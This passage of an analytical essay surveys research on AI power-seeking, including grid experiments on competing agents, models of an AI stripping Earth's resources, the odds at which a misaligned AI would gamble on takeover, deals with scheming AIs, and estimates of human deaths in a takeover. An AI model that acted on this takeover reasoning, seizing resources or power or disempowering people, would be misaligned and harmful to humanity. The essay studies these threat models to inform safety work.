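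A game with an AI whose goals were unrelated to ours would fall somewhere between these two. The AI would sometimes want what we want and sometimes not, and the theorem doesn't establish how its power would affect ours.

### Unrelated goals on a grid

*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, 2022) and the work leading up to it studied this middle case by experiment. Two simulated agents, one standing for a human and one for an AI, share a board of cells. At each step, both agents can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. A state consists of both agents' positions, such as the human in the centre and the AI in a corner. Each agent's goal gives every state a random value between 0 and 1.

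For each of many goals, Harris and Suo worked out the human's best behaviour when the AI moved at random. They then kept that behaviour fixed and worked out the AI's best response to it. Finally, they calculated how much reward each agent could expect from each state, averaged over many pairs of goals. They call this average POWER too, but for the human it measures how much reward its old behaviour earns against a much more capable AI, rather than the most it could earn.

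They chose this procedure to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that human behavior is effectively fixed while it learns. The procedure also avoids a technical problem. If both agents kept adapting to each other, they might settle into any of several equilibria, and each agent's POWER could depend on which one they reached.

Their smallest board was a 3 × 3 grid. Each agent could stand in any of the nine cells, including the one the other was in, so there were 81 states. Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all 81. A correlation of 1 would mean their POWER rose and fell together perfectly, and −1 would mean one always rose as the other fell.

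When the agents' goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5. The human had the most POWER when the AI was stuck in a corner and the human stood in the centre, where it had the most options. The AI also had the most POWER in the centre, but the human's position made almost no difference to it. Harris and Suo use the term "instrumental misalignment-by-default" to describe how positions that help one agent tend to hurt the other, even though their final goals are unrelated.

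When the agents' goals were identical, the correlation was exactly 1, because both agents always received the same reward. The human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.9206) than with their positions reversed (0.9139). It gained more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own because the AI was better at getting what they both wanted.

Harris and Suo then looked at cases in between. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero only once their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2. Harris and Suo produced that reward correlation by giving the AI exactly the human's goal in a fifth of cases and an unrelated goal in the rest, so the result doesn't show that an AI need only share a fifth of our concerns. An AI that always gave some small weight to the human's goal might need a different correlation. They warn that the relationship between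 the two correlations depends strongly on how they mixed the goals. They also note that correlation is a poor measure of alignment in general. A capable AI would aim for its very best outcomes, and these can be among the human's worst even if the two sets of rewards are highly correlated overall.

The larger board was a maze of 31 cells, with junctions, corridors and dead ends. It had 961 states when the agents could share a cell. In some runs they couldn't, which left 930 states and let each agent block the other's way. Harris and Suo also varied how far ahead the agents looked. A short-sighted agent (γ = 0.1) valued a reward one step later at a tenth of an immediate one, while a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99) valued the two almost equally. The agents' goals were unrelated to each other in every run, and the table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

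| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents were in less conflict when they could block each other's moves. Each had fewer moves available when the other was next to it, so they shared an interest in keeping their distance.

It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The AI had the most POWER, and the human had little, when the human was inside a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right and the AI was close enough to block the way out. This is the same kind of power the bridge owner has, and nobody had told the AI to seek it. Signs of this blocking tactic appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose somewhere above 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo.

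### Why the agents on the grid compete

"Unrelated" has an unusual meaning in these results, which seem to show that unrelated goals are enough to set an AI against people. Harris and Suo attached a reward to each combination of the two agents' positions, so each agent cares where the other one is. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards.

Suppose instead that each agent cared only about which cell it was in. Because the agents can pass through each other on the 3 × 3 grid, neither could then help or hinder the other. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own cell, so the correlation over all 81 combinations of positions would be exactly zero. The −0.5 correlation therefore depends entirely on giving the agents preferences about each other's positions.

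The agents are like two flatmates with one television. Whoever holds the remote decides what both of them watch, even if their tastes are unrelated and they sometimes want the same programme. Tarsney's friends ordering a pizza avoid this problem because each of them will give way, which the agents on the grid never do. If each flatmate had a television, one could get a better remote without the other losing anything.

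The usual argument for danger concerns an AI that is indifferent to people, but the AI in this experiment has strong and arbitrary preferences about where the human is on the grid. Even an indifferent AI could compete with the human for space. The runs in which agents couldn't share a cell include some of this competition, but they don't separate its effect from that of the joint rewards. Repeating those runs with agents that cared only about their own cells would show how much of the conflict came from competition for space.

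People care about far more than their immediate surroundings. If an AI covered a forest with solar panels, many people who had never been there would think they had lost something. So it is fairly realistic to assume that the human's rewards depend on what the AI does, though less realistic to assume that the AI's rewards depend on the human in the same way.

Freezing the human also makes the results look worse for people. A person whom an AI had trapped in a corridor would avoid that corridor next time, but the human on the grid never learns that the AI has stopped moving at random. The AI can therefore exploit the human's behaviour almost perfectly, which Harris and Suo think is why the human's position hardly affects the AI's POWER. In early tests, their results also depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning. Freezing the human would be a reasonable simplification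 if people were too slow to respond to an AI, but it fits much less well while they can still notice what an AI is doing and change their own behaviour or switch the AI off.

The agents also can't make a deal, because the values of the states never change and so neither agent can produce anything the other wants. An AI that needed the human to stand in a particular cell couldn't offer anything in return. The experiment therefore leaves out whatever both sides might gain from trade.

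A strong negative correlation doesn't show that either agent loses much POWER, because it measures only how consistently one agent's POWER falls as the other's rises. In one comparison on the maze, a short-sighted human had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653, about 4 per cent less, when the AI was at a junction, where it had more options. The correlation would have been the same if the AI's arrival had raised the human's POWER by 0.2 in every state, which would have left the human much better off. The experiments compare positions only within a world that already contains a capable AI, so they don't show whether the human would have more POWER without one.

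Harris and Suo describe their work as a set of existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, drawn from a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They think the conflict between agents with unrelated goals is fairly robust, but they say they could be wrong and would welcome a more methodical study. They also point out that real rewards are sparser than the ones they used, with most of the value often concentrated in a few outcomes. This could matter a great deal, because two agents that each value only a few outcomes highly might rarely have reason to interact with the same cells, or might both place a high value on the same one.

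The existence proof is still useful. An AI's power comes at someone else's expense if both care about the same outcome, want different things from it, and can't reach an agreement. We can't learn how often an AI and people would be in that position from a grid with randomly chosen rewards, because it depends on what the AI wants and what else is available to it.

People can lose power even when an AI isn't seeking any for itself. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained simulated assistants, in worlds with more than one person, to increase one person's empowerment, a measure of how much someone can control their surroundings. Other researchers had proposed this as an aim for helpful AI because an assistant can pursue it without knowing what the person wants. Yang and colleagues found that such an assistant could significantly reduce another person's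 influence and rewards. In a shared house, for example, a robot might clear one resident's way to the kitchen by piling everything outside someone else's door.

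## Are resources scarce enough to force a conflict?

Harris and Suo's agents were confined to a nine-cell grid, but the universe is much larger. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model in which abundant resources do not protect anyone from a powerful AI. The model was built to test claims like that of the physicist Frank Tipler, who has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would get what they need elsewhere and leave humanity alone.

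### Stripping a region

The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state, such as "forest" or "solar farm". At every step, the AI allocates resources to the regions and can keep some in reserve. It then picks an action for each region from those that the allocated resources allow. The action changes the region's state and may use up resources, return them or yield new ones. The AI can use resources gained in one region in any other, and this is the only way that regions affect each other. A "resource" can be energy or metal, but also a technology or the means of reaching a distant region.

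After the last step, the AI scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. It always follows a plan that maximizes the total. The AI is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that gives back whatever the AI put into a region and yields something extra. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later repay it. They prove three theorems:

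1. Suppose the AI is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that one of its best plans leaves spare. Then at least one best plan takes something from the region.
2. If the proceeds would also let the AI do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every best plan takes something.
3. The same is true of an AI that does care about the region, provided that it gains more elsewhere than the difference between the region's best and worst states.

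They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit destroys it for good and gives the AI one unit of energy, which it can use to turn a 0 into a 1. The AI wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a row of four bits, and the AI cares only about another row, which reads 0000. It will burn the people's bits and use the energy to turn its own row into 1111.

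The people's row isn't safe even if the AI cares about it. Suppose it reads 0101, which is how the people like it, but the AI prefers 1s there too. If there are no other regions, the AI will burn one of the 0s and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

If the indifferent AI's own row instead starts as 0011, it needs only two units of energy, so it has no use for the people's other two bits. It may burn them anyway, since it doesn't care about them, but it gains nothing by doing so. The AI strips the region almost bare only if it has enough uses for the energy.

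In the model, an AI has no reason to touch a region in three cases. Taking the resources may not be worth the effort, for instance because the AI's machines could do more elsewhere. The AI may have no use for more resources. Or it may value the region as it is more than what it would gain from the resources. Having plenty elsewhere doesn't by itself remove the reason to take more. An AI already mining a thousand asteroids would still gain by taking the Earth's resources too, if they were worth the effort.

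Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that advanced AI would pursue its instrumental goals at humanity's expense. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. On these figures, the land would receive as much energy from sunlight in about ten days as its living matter contains, so an AI that planned to stay would mainly want the land.

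The theorems prove less than the example with bits suggests. They guarantee only that the AI takes something at some point, which could be as little as a bucket of sand. They don't show that it takes the sand by force, because buying it would also count as an action that yields resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and expect the AI to trade for as long as trading brings in more than force would. Their model also treats people as part of the environment. The people in a region can resist only in ways the AI has already foreseen, and the AI always finds the best plan.

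### Has the model proved anything new?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the first two theorems plausible but unsurprising. An AI that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning with little care for them. But the argument for catastrophe is supposed to cover many kinds of AI, including those that care somewhat about people.

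The third theorem does cover such AIs, but Thorstad thinks it shows only that they would sometimes move resources to where they expected to do more good. Most people and institutions sometimes do this, and they should. A catastrophe requires an AI that is likely both to face a trade-off large enough to disempower humanity and to think it worth making. He finds no argument in the model that AIs would meet these conditions.

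He also points out that someone has to choose how much weight the AI gives each region, and its designers could easily give the human region a large weight. The AI would then take resources from other regions to benefit ours. This would stop it from taking from people to improve another region, but it wouldn't help the people who liked 0101, because the AI would care a lot about the state of their region without preferring the state they prefer. Thorstad replies that the theorems don't show that an AI's preferences would differ from ours in this way. He is right, but his remedy works only if the designers can tell the AI what a good state would be.

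Thorstad suggests other safeguards. Designers could limit how much value the AI can assign to any outcome, make it averse to risk, or forbid certain acts outright. They could also have it estimate how likely people are to judge an act non-catastrophic, and ignore any act for which that probability is too low. He thinks it odd to suppose that an AI could be clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to follow such rules. But a clever AI could understand a rule without being motivated to keep it. Thorstad accepts that someone might argue this about a superintelligence, but says they can't just assume it.

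The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that powerful AIs aren't necessarily dangerous, and that designers could avoid building AIs that maximise anything or give AIs goals that take proper account of people. They expect this to be hard, while Thorstad thinks nobody has ruled out easy solutions. The model can't be used to settle that disagreement, because the AI's goal is one of its assumptions. It does provide an answer to Tipler, since an AI with the wrong goal could strip the Earth of resources however many there were elsewhere.

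### How much is enough?

An AI that eventually runs out of uses for resources behaves very differently from one that never does. Suppose an AI can either keep 10 per cent of all resources for certain or try to seize everything, with a 40 per cent chance of success and nothing left if it fails. The table compares four ways in which the AI might value resources, with the value of having all of them set to 1.

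| How value rises with resources | Keeping 10% | Gambling | What the AI does | Share at which it stops gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.10 | 0.40 | Gambles | 40% |
| As the square root | 0.32 | 0.40 | Gambles | 16% |
| As the cube root | 0.46 | 0.40 | Keeps its share | 6.4% |
| In proportion up to 5%, then no further | 1.00 | 0.40 | Keeps its share | 2% |

In the first row the AI is insatiable and in the last it is satiable. The second row shows that cooperation isn't always the better choice for the AI, even when each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. The value also has to level off quickly, or the AI's share has to be larger. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an insatiable AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over, which people would have to offer more than half the universe to make cooperation the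 better choice. Forethought therefore suggests that companies try to train AIs that value extra money and computing power less as they gain more.

Even a satiable AI may fight if it has too little. If the AI in the last row had 1 per cent of resources instead of 10, its share would be worth only 0.2 and it would gamble. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares easily satisfied wants to human hunger. Hunger is easy to satisfy and compatible with being a good person, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

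An AI's goal could also be only partly satiable. Suppose four fifths of what it values is fully achieved once it has 5 per cent of resources, and the other fifth grows in proportion to its share. If having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0, keeping 10 per cent is worth 0.82. The AI would then reject a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of gaining everything and a 60 per cent chance of losing everything, but it would attack if its chance of success were above 82 per cent. The satiable part of its goal therefore protects people only while the AI has a serious chance of losing.

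Like Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips, even a satiable AI may want more resources to be surer of success. This motive is missing from the table because the AI's 10 per cent is completely safe there. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance that people will take it back. The AI doesn't care about having more than enough, so it compares only its chances of ending up with enough. If it keeps the peace, that chance is 90 per cent. A takeover with a 95 per cent chance of success would be better, and one with a 40 per cent chance would be far worse. A desire for certainty can therefore favour peace or war, and people can make peace more attractive by making the AI's share more secure.

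*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) defines goal robust power as a position from which an agent can achieve its goal in many different circumstances. A traveller with money for a taxi has more of it than one who will be stranded if the bus breaks down. Levinstein and Rushing expect AIs with distant goals to seek this kind of power, but think it much less clear that they would try to control the resources people need. Someone who wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter could become famous first, pay people to follow them, get good at writing scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow. The best option depends on the person's abilities and what they already have. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

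A satiable goal is different from an instruction to stop at the first plan that is good enough. The idea of stopping there goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that such an instruction would make an AI safe. The instruction would still allow the AI to build a second powerful AI that pursues the goal without any such limit, which is one sure way to produce a good enough result.

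### When neither side can have enough

Even if the AI and the people are both insatiable, and each values resources in proportion to the amount, there are at least seven ways for both sides to gain. The situation would be zero-sum if there were a fixed amount of a single resource, each side cared only about its own share, and both agreed on the probability of every outcome.

Two of them come from things that both sides can use at once. If both need the same facts about physics, they can pay for one set of experiments instead of two. They can also share the cost of protection against an asteroid, a hostile alien civilisation or a physical disaster that would destroy everything in its path. A far more capable AI would still want the knowledge and the protection, and people might benefit even if they contributed nothing. For example, an AI that deflected an asteroid to save its own data centres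 would also protect people. But the AI could keep its discoveries secret, and it wouldn't need people to share the cost if it could take their money.

The two sides may also share some values. Say each has ten units of resources to spend, and a unit spent on its own projects is worth 1 to it and nothing to the other. A unit spent on great music is worth 0.6 to each. Acting alone, each spends everything on its own projects and gets 10. If they agree to spend all twenty units on music, each gets 12. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* has an example with a much larger gain, in which each person's total rises from 1 to 1,000 when they all contribute to something everyone values.

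A strong enough AI could do better than 12 by seizing all 20 units and spending them on its own projects. People would then get nothing, even though the AI likes music. But if the AI valued each unit spent on music at 1.2, it would spend everything on music whoever owned the resources, and people would still get 12. So people can benefit from sharing values with an AI even when it is far more capable than they are, provided that it cares more about the goals it shares with them than about its other goals.

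The fourth way is to divide different kinds of resource according to who values them most, as the AI and the farmers could with the plateau and the valley. In space, people might prefer nearby galaxies because they dislike waiting, while a patient AI might be happy with more of the distant ones. The fifth is to make one thing serve both purposes. Sheep can graze under solar panels, and if the shared field gives 70 per cent of the wool and 70 per cent of the electricity it would give if used for only one of them, both sides do better than they would with half a field each. This is probably rare for more demanding goals, because a design that serves both sides may give each less than half of what its own design would. An AI that could easily take the whole field, or all the galaxies, would have no need to compromise.

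A sixth consideration is comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better than people at everything, both can gain if the AI does the work where its advantage is greatest and people do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. These gains could matter a great deal while people still do much of the world's work, but it is less clear that they would matter once both had the best possible technology.

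The last is a difference in beliefs. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of finding metal in a certain asteroid, and people think the chance is 30 per cent. If they each bet one unit at even odds, the AI expects to gain 0.6 units and the people expect to gain 0.4. One side will lose the bet, so both expect to gain only until the result is known. Of the seven, this is also the first to disappear as the gap in ability grows, because people would be foolish to bet against an AI that knew far more than they did. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the related point that some deals are good for both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so they have to make those deals before they find out.

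These possibilities show that two insatiable parties needn't be enemies, but most of them give a much stronger AI little reason to leave people anything.

### Before and after access to space

For now, AI and people depend on the same land, electricity and computer chips. People can increase the supply of all three, but building a power station or a chip factory takes years, so in the short run giving more to one user often leaves less for others. Scarcity is therefore a bigger problem early on than it would be later.

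But an early AI also has the most to lose from a fight, because it needs people to make its chips and keep its power on. Levinstein and Rushing note that an AI with no physical presence may want people around to trade with, and that its reliance on electricity and the internet could make a takeover much harder. Even an insatiable AI with only a 1 per cent chance of seizing everything does better by accepting any secure share above 1 per cent. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers deals with misaligned AIs that have about this small a chance of succeeding. It concludes that a deal can work even if such AIs are insatiable, and that it matters more that they don't want people to do anything deeply abhorrent.

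Access to space would make far more resources available. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the prospect of such growth could make rivals less inclined to fight. It also argues that it often makes sense to measure the value of very large quantities on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in resources adds the same value.

Suppose an AI gains one point of value each time its resources grow tenfold, and that it and humanity each have half of today's resources. Seizing humanity's half would gain it 0.3 points. If the total grew a thousandfold and they kept sharing it equally, the AI would gain 3 points. It could then gain another 0.3 by seizing humanity's half. But if failure would leave it with only the resources it started with, it would be risking 3 points to gain 0.3, which is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 91 per cent. An AI that valued resources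 in proportion to their quantity would take the same risk at roughly even odds. Growth therefore does much more to discourage the first kind of AI from seizing resources than the second.

Growth also changes which resources the AI needs to take. Levinstein and Rushing point out that controlling one of Jupiter's moons might be crucial to some goals but wouldn't decide humanity's fate, whereas controlling all the iron on Earth would. If the AI had access to enough moons, it would need the Earth much less, though an insatiable AI would still have some use for it.

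The greatest danger from scarcity may come between these two periods. Once machines can run the power stations and chip factories, an AI no longer needs people to keep it running, but it still has to use the Earth's metal and energy to build its first spacecraft and the factories that make them. A patient AI could send out a small fleet and let it multiply, but one in a hurry would want as much of the Earth as it could get.

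## Would an AI spare people if that cost it little?

Even an insatiable AI might leave people alone if it could use the rest of the solar system, because Earth is such a small part of it and receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light.

### Earth's share of the Sun

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance *d*, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, catches only what would fall on a disc of area π*R*², so its share is

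π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Earth has a radius of about 6.37 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) but left a gap that kept Earth in daylight, it would give up as much energy in a year as the Sun produces in about a seventieth of a second.

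Optimists conclude that AI and people would have little reason to fight. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that AI does best in a cold vacuum, so it would prefer space and have no reason to compete with us for a wet planet.

Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in 2024 with an analogy. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that gives him no reason to do it, so you shouldn't expect him to. Likewise, an AI that cared nothing for anyone on Earth would block Earth's sunlight to collect a little more energy.

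Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one reader's estimate. But he gives it to causes he has chosen. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. This part of the reply is weaker, because an AI's concerns wouldn't be random. People wrote most of what today's AI systems learn from, and developers train those systems to deal with people, so an AI is more likely to have preferences about people than about most things, whether or not those preferences are good for people.

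Yudkowsky is right that the optimists' argument depends very little on the size of the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so using only the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### How much concern would be enough?

If sparing people takes so little of an AI's resources, even a very small concern for them could be enough for it to do so. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued this in exchanges with Soares. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that an AI would gain roughly a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals,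 including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

His main evidence that an AI might have such a concern is that humans do. People kill cows when it serves another goal, but he thinks they would collectively give up much more than a millionth of their resources to let weaker creatures have what those creatures want. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, so he finds it strange to be almost certain that an AI would have no such concern. An AI may also have a jumble of preferences, and the more it has, the more likely it is that one of them favours people. Training would put little pressure on a concern so small that it rarely changed what the AI did.

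Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents that AI training is very unlikely to repeat. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that if many separate circumstances each made humans kinder, other minds have probably had some of their own that did the same. For instance, developers reward AI systems for being kind to people and train them to imitate humans, who are often kind. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is almost no chance that an AI would care even a little about people, but the single example of humans can't show that the chance is high. Christiano also accepts that an AI would stop being kind if it was trained for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

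### Concern for what?

Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans. He doubts this would help people much, because getting an AI to care about them in the right way, even a little, seems to him almost as hard as giving it the goals we intend.

Soares suggests that if an AI set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, only the most careful wishers might end up alive and well. The AI would have to decide, for example, whether satisfying a baby's wishes included letting the baby grow up. It might also find something it liked better than the people it started with. Soares says he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping them develop minds capable of friendship, a change the fish might not see as a favour.

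Christiano answers that most people who were trying to help a weaker species would notice if it hated their plan, and would try something else. They wouldn't need a complete theory of what the species wanted to avoid killing it. He seems right about anyone who is really trying to help, since paying attention to objections is part of helping. But an AI might not care about people in that way. An AI trained to satisfy customers might come to value reports of satisfaction, and it could get far more of those from simulated customers than from real ones.

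In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Not in the way that matters." They warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice and will therefore leave people a respectable share of resources. An AI can behave well today for many reasons, and most of them wouldn't lead it to look after people once it no longer had to.

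The exchange with Christiano made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep the existing humans and warp them into something it preferred, rather than kill them. So part of the remaining disagreement is about whether the survivors would have lives they wanted.

### Obstacles, side effects and survivors

The sunlight argument is about an AI that has already taken control and is deciding what to do with the Sun, but people could die well before that. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, this would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He counts changing someone beyond recognition without their consent as death, so his figures include much of what worries Soares.

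| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | About 25% of people |
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people |
| An AI's wish to kill or alter people | 4% | Not estimated separately; 8% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial growth doesn't cause extinction anyway. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the numbers are mainly useful for showing which causes he takes most seriously.

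An AI might kill people during a takeover because they could switch it off or build a rival. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replies in a comment on Soares's post that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

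Shulman's reply works for an AI that already controls the solar system. An AI still fighting for control has no such surplus, and a small concern for people is unlikely to restrain it if killing them would noticeably improve its odds. The risk to people as obstacles is therefore greatest during that fight. Greenblatt expects more deaths from a weaker AI for this reason, although he notes that killing fewer people might help it keep human allies. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It adds that the prospect of a rival could force a young AI to act before it was ready.

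People could also die because an AI's industry made Earth uninhabitable. Its factories might boil the oceans or use up the living world for materials. Christiano thinks this is a much more important danger than the loss of sunlight. Preventing it would mainly delay the AI, which would have to build more slowly or more carefully. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually reach, since it could spread across galaxies over billions of years.

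He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least this much motive to keep people alive. This includes cases where the AI doesn't care about people but expects someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. One reader of his notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Pessimists and moderates disagree mostly because they estimate this probability differently, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

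Even if an AI had a motive to spare people, Greenblatt sees about a one in five chance that the motive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might value everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait. It would then lose nearly 1 per cent of what it valued by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than Greenblatt's estimate for a patient AI. Several AIs might also be racing one another. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but an AI that fell a few days behind its rivals could lose most of its share. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he worries less about long struggles over resources. An AI might also fail to act on a very small wish to spare people, as people often fail to act on their own very small wishes.

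An AI that spared people might still not preserve the world as it is now. Greenblatt points out that it could destroy the oceans and the wildlife while keeping people in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving Earth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take even fewer, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI with only a slight concern for people has a reason to choose the arrangement that satisfies that concern with the fewest resources.

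### Survival and control

An AI would give up little by sparing people only because they would get so little. If it left a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, it would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. If it gave people half of the Sun's energy, it would give up about a billion times as much.

The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85 per cent gave an example of an AI that would give up full use of the Sun to spare people, but would never give them another star. Suppose the AI counts each human it kills as a loss of 1, and values a star at 10 if people control it and 1,000 if the AI does. Killing eight billion people to get full use of the Sun would lose it eight billion and gain it at most 1,000. Giving people another star would lose it 990.

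Mohseni's model gives the same result if we change what people need. At κ = 100, the AI left people nothing even though it gave their interests as much weight as its own goal, but those people needed a large share of everything to do well (*s* = 4). Suppose instead that a few ten-billionths of the total would give them nearly everything they wanted (*s* = ten billion). Then, with κ still at 100, the AI spares people if it gives their interests a weight of only one millionth. Its payoff is highest when people hold about 4.6 parts in ten billion, almost exactly Earth's share of the sunlight, which gives them 99 per cent of the most they could have. So a tiny concern for people can be enough if they want only to go on living on Earth, though even a large one may fail if they want a substantial share of the future.

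*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a world where people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People might live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened. Bales calls this disenfranchisement. He distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, and from domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. He accepts that some would not count disenfranchisement as disempowerment, since people could still run a flourishing society of their own.

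How secure that society was would depend on why the AI had left it alone. Bales suggests that people might keep Earth because they had weapons destructive enough to make taking it too risky, in which case they would have some power of their own. If they kept it only because the AI slightly preferred that they survive, the AI could end the arrangement whenever its preferences or circumstances changed, and they could not stop it. The arrangement would also limit what people could become. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so people with a small share could never grow into the equals of the strongest AIs.

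People disagree about how much would still be lost if an AI spared humanity. Soares cares mainly about what happens to the wider universe, and says that for this purpose it doesn't much matter whether humanity ends up dead or in an alien zoo. Shulman replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who warns them of near-certain death needs good grounds for it. An AI would give up little by sparing people, which is a reason to doubt that warning, but almost no reason for people to expect a say in what the AI does with everything else.

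## When would trading with people pay better than taking from them?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone, or even pay them, if they could do something useful for it. A superintelligence would be better than people at almost everything, but it might still gain by hiring them because of comparative advantage, a principle described by the economist David Ricardo.

### Chips and meals

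Suppose an AI needs computer chips for a project and meals for its human workers. In an hour it can make 100 chips or 100 meals, while a person can make 1 chip or 4 meals. The AI is therefore 100 times as fast as a person at making chips, but only 25 times as fast at making meals.

The AI gives up making one chip for every meal it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a chip. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in meals, which means they give up less of other goods than the AI does to make each one.

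If the two agree on half a chip per meal, the person can spend the hour cooking four meals and earn 2 chips instead of making 1. The AI gives up 2 chips for the meals, instead of the 4 it would have given up by cooking them itself. Any price between a quarter of a chip and a whole chip per meal leaves both better off.

However capable an AI is, it can't use the same time or computing power for two things at once. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses the hopeful argument that an AI would therefore have a use for creatures far weaker than itself.

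### What the theorem leaves out

This calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a powerful AI could also take the person's resources. The person needs land to live on and energy to cook with. If the AI could use these to make 10 more chips an hour, it would gain 10 by taking them and only 2 by trading. Cheaper meals wouldn't change this, because even at a quarter of a chip per meal the AI would gain only 3. At the original price, trade is better for the AI only if taking these resources would reduce its output by more than 8 chips an hour, for instance through fighting and repairs.

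The theorem assumes that neither side can take what the other has. If the law made the AI pay for the land, the owner could charge up to 10 chips an hour, far more than anyone could earn by cooking. Without that legal protection, the land's value would put its owner in danger.

Nor does the theorem promise anyone a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after people had lorries, but their work seldom paid for their feed, and Europe now has about 90 per cent fewer horses than in 1890. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that the same could happen to people. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. His model of the economy is

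output = *A* *L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *W* is land. The exponents are positive and add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output.

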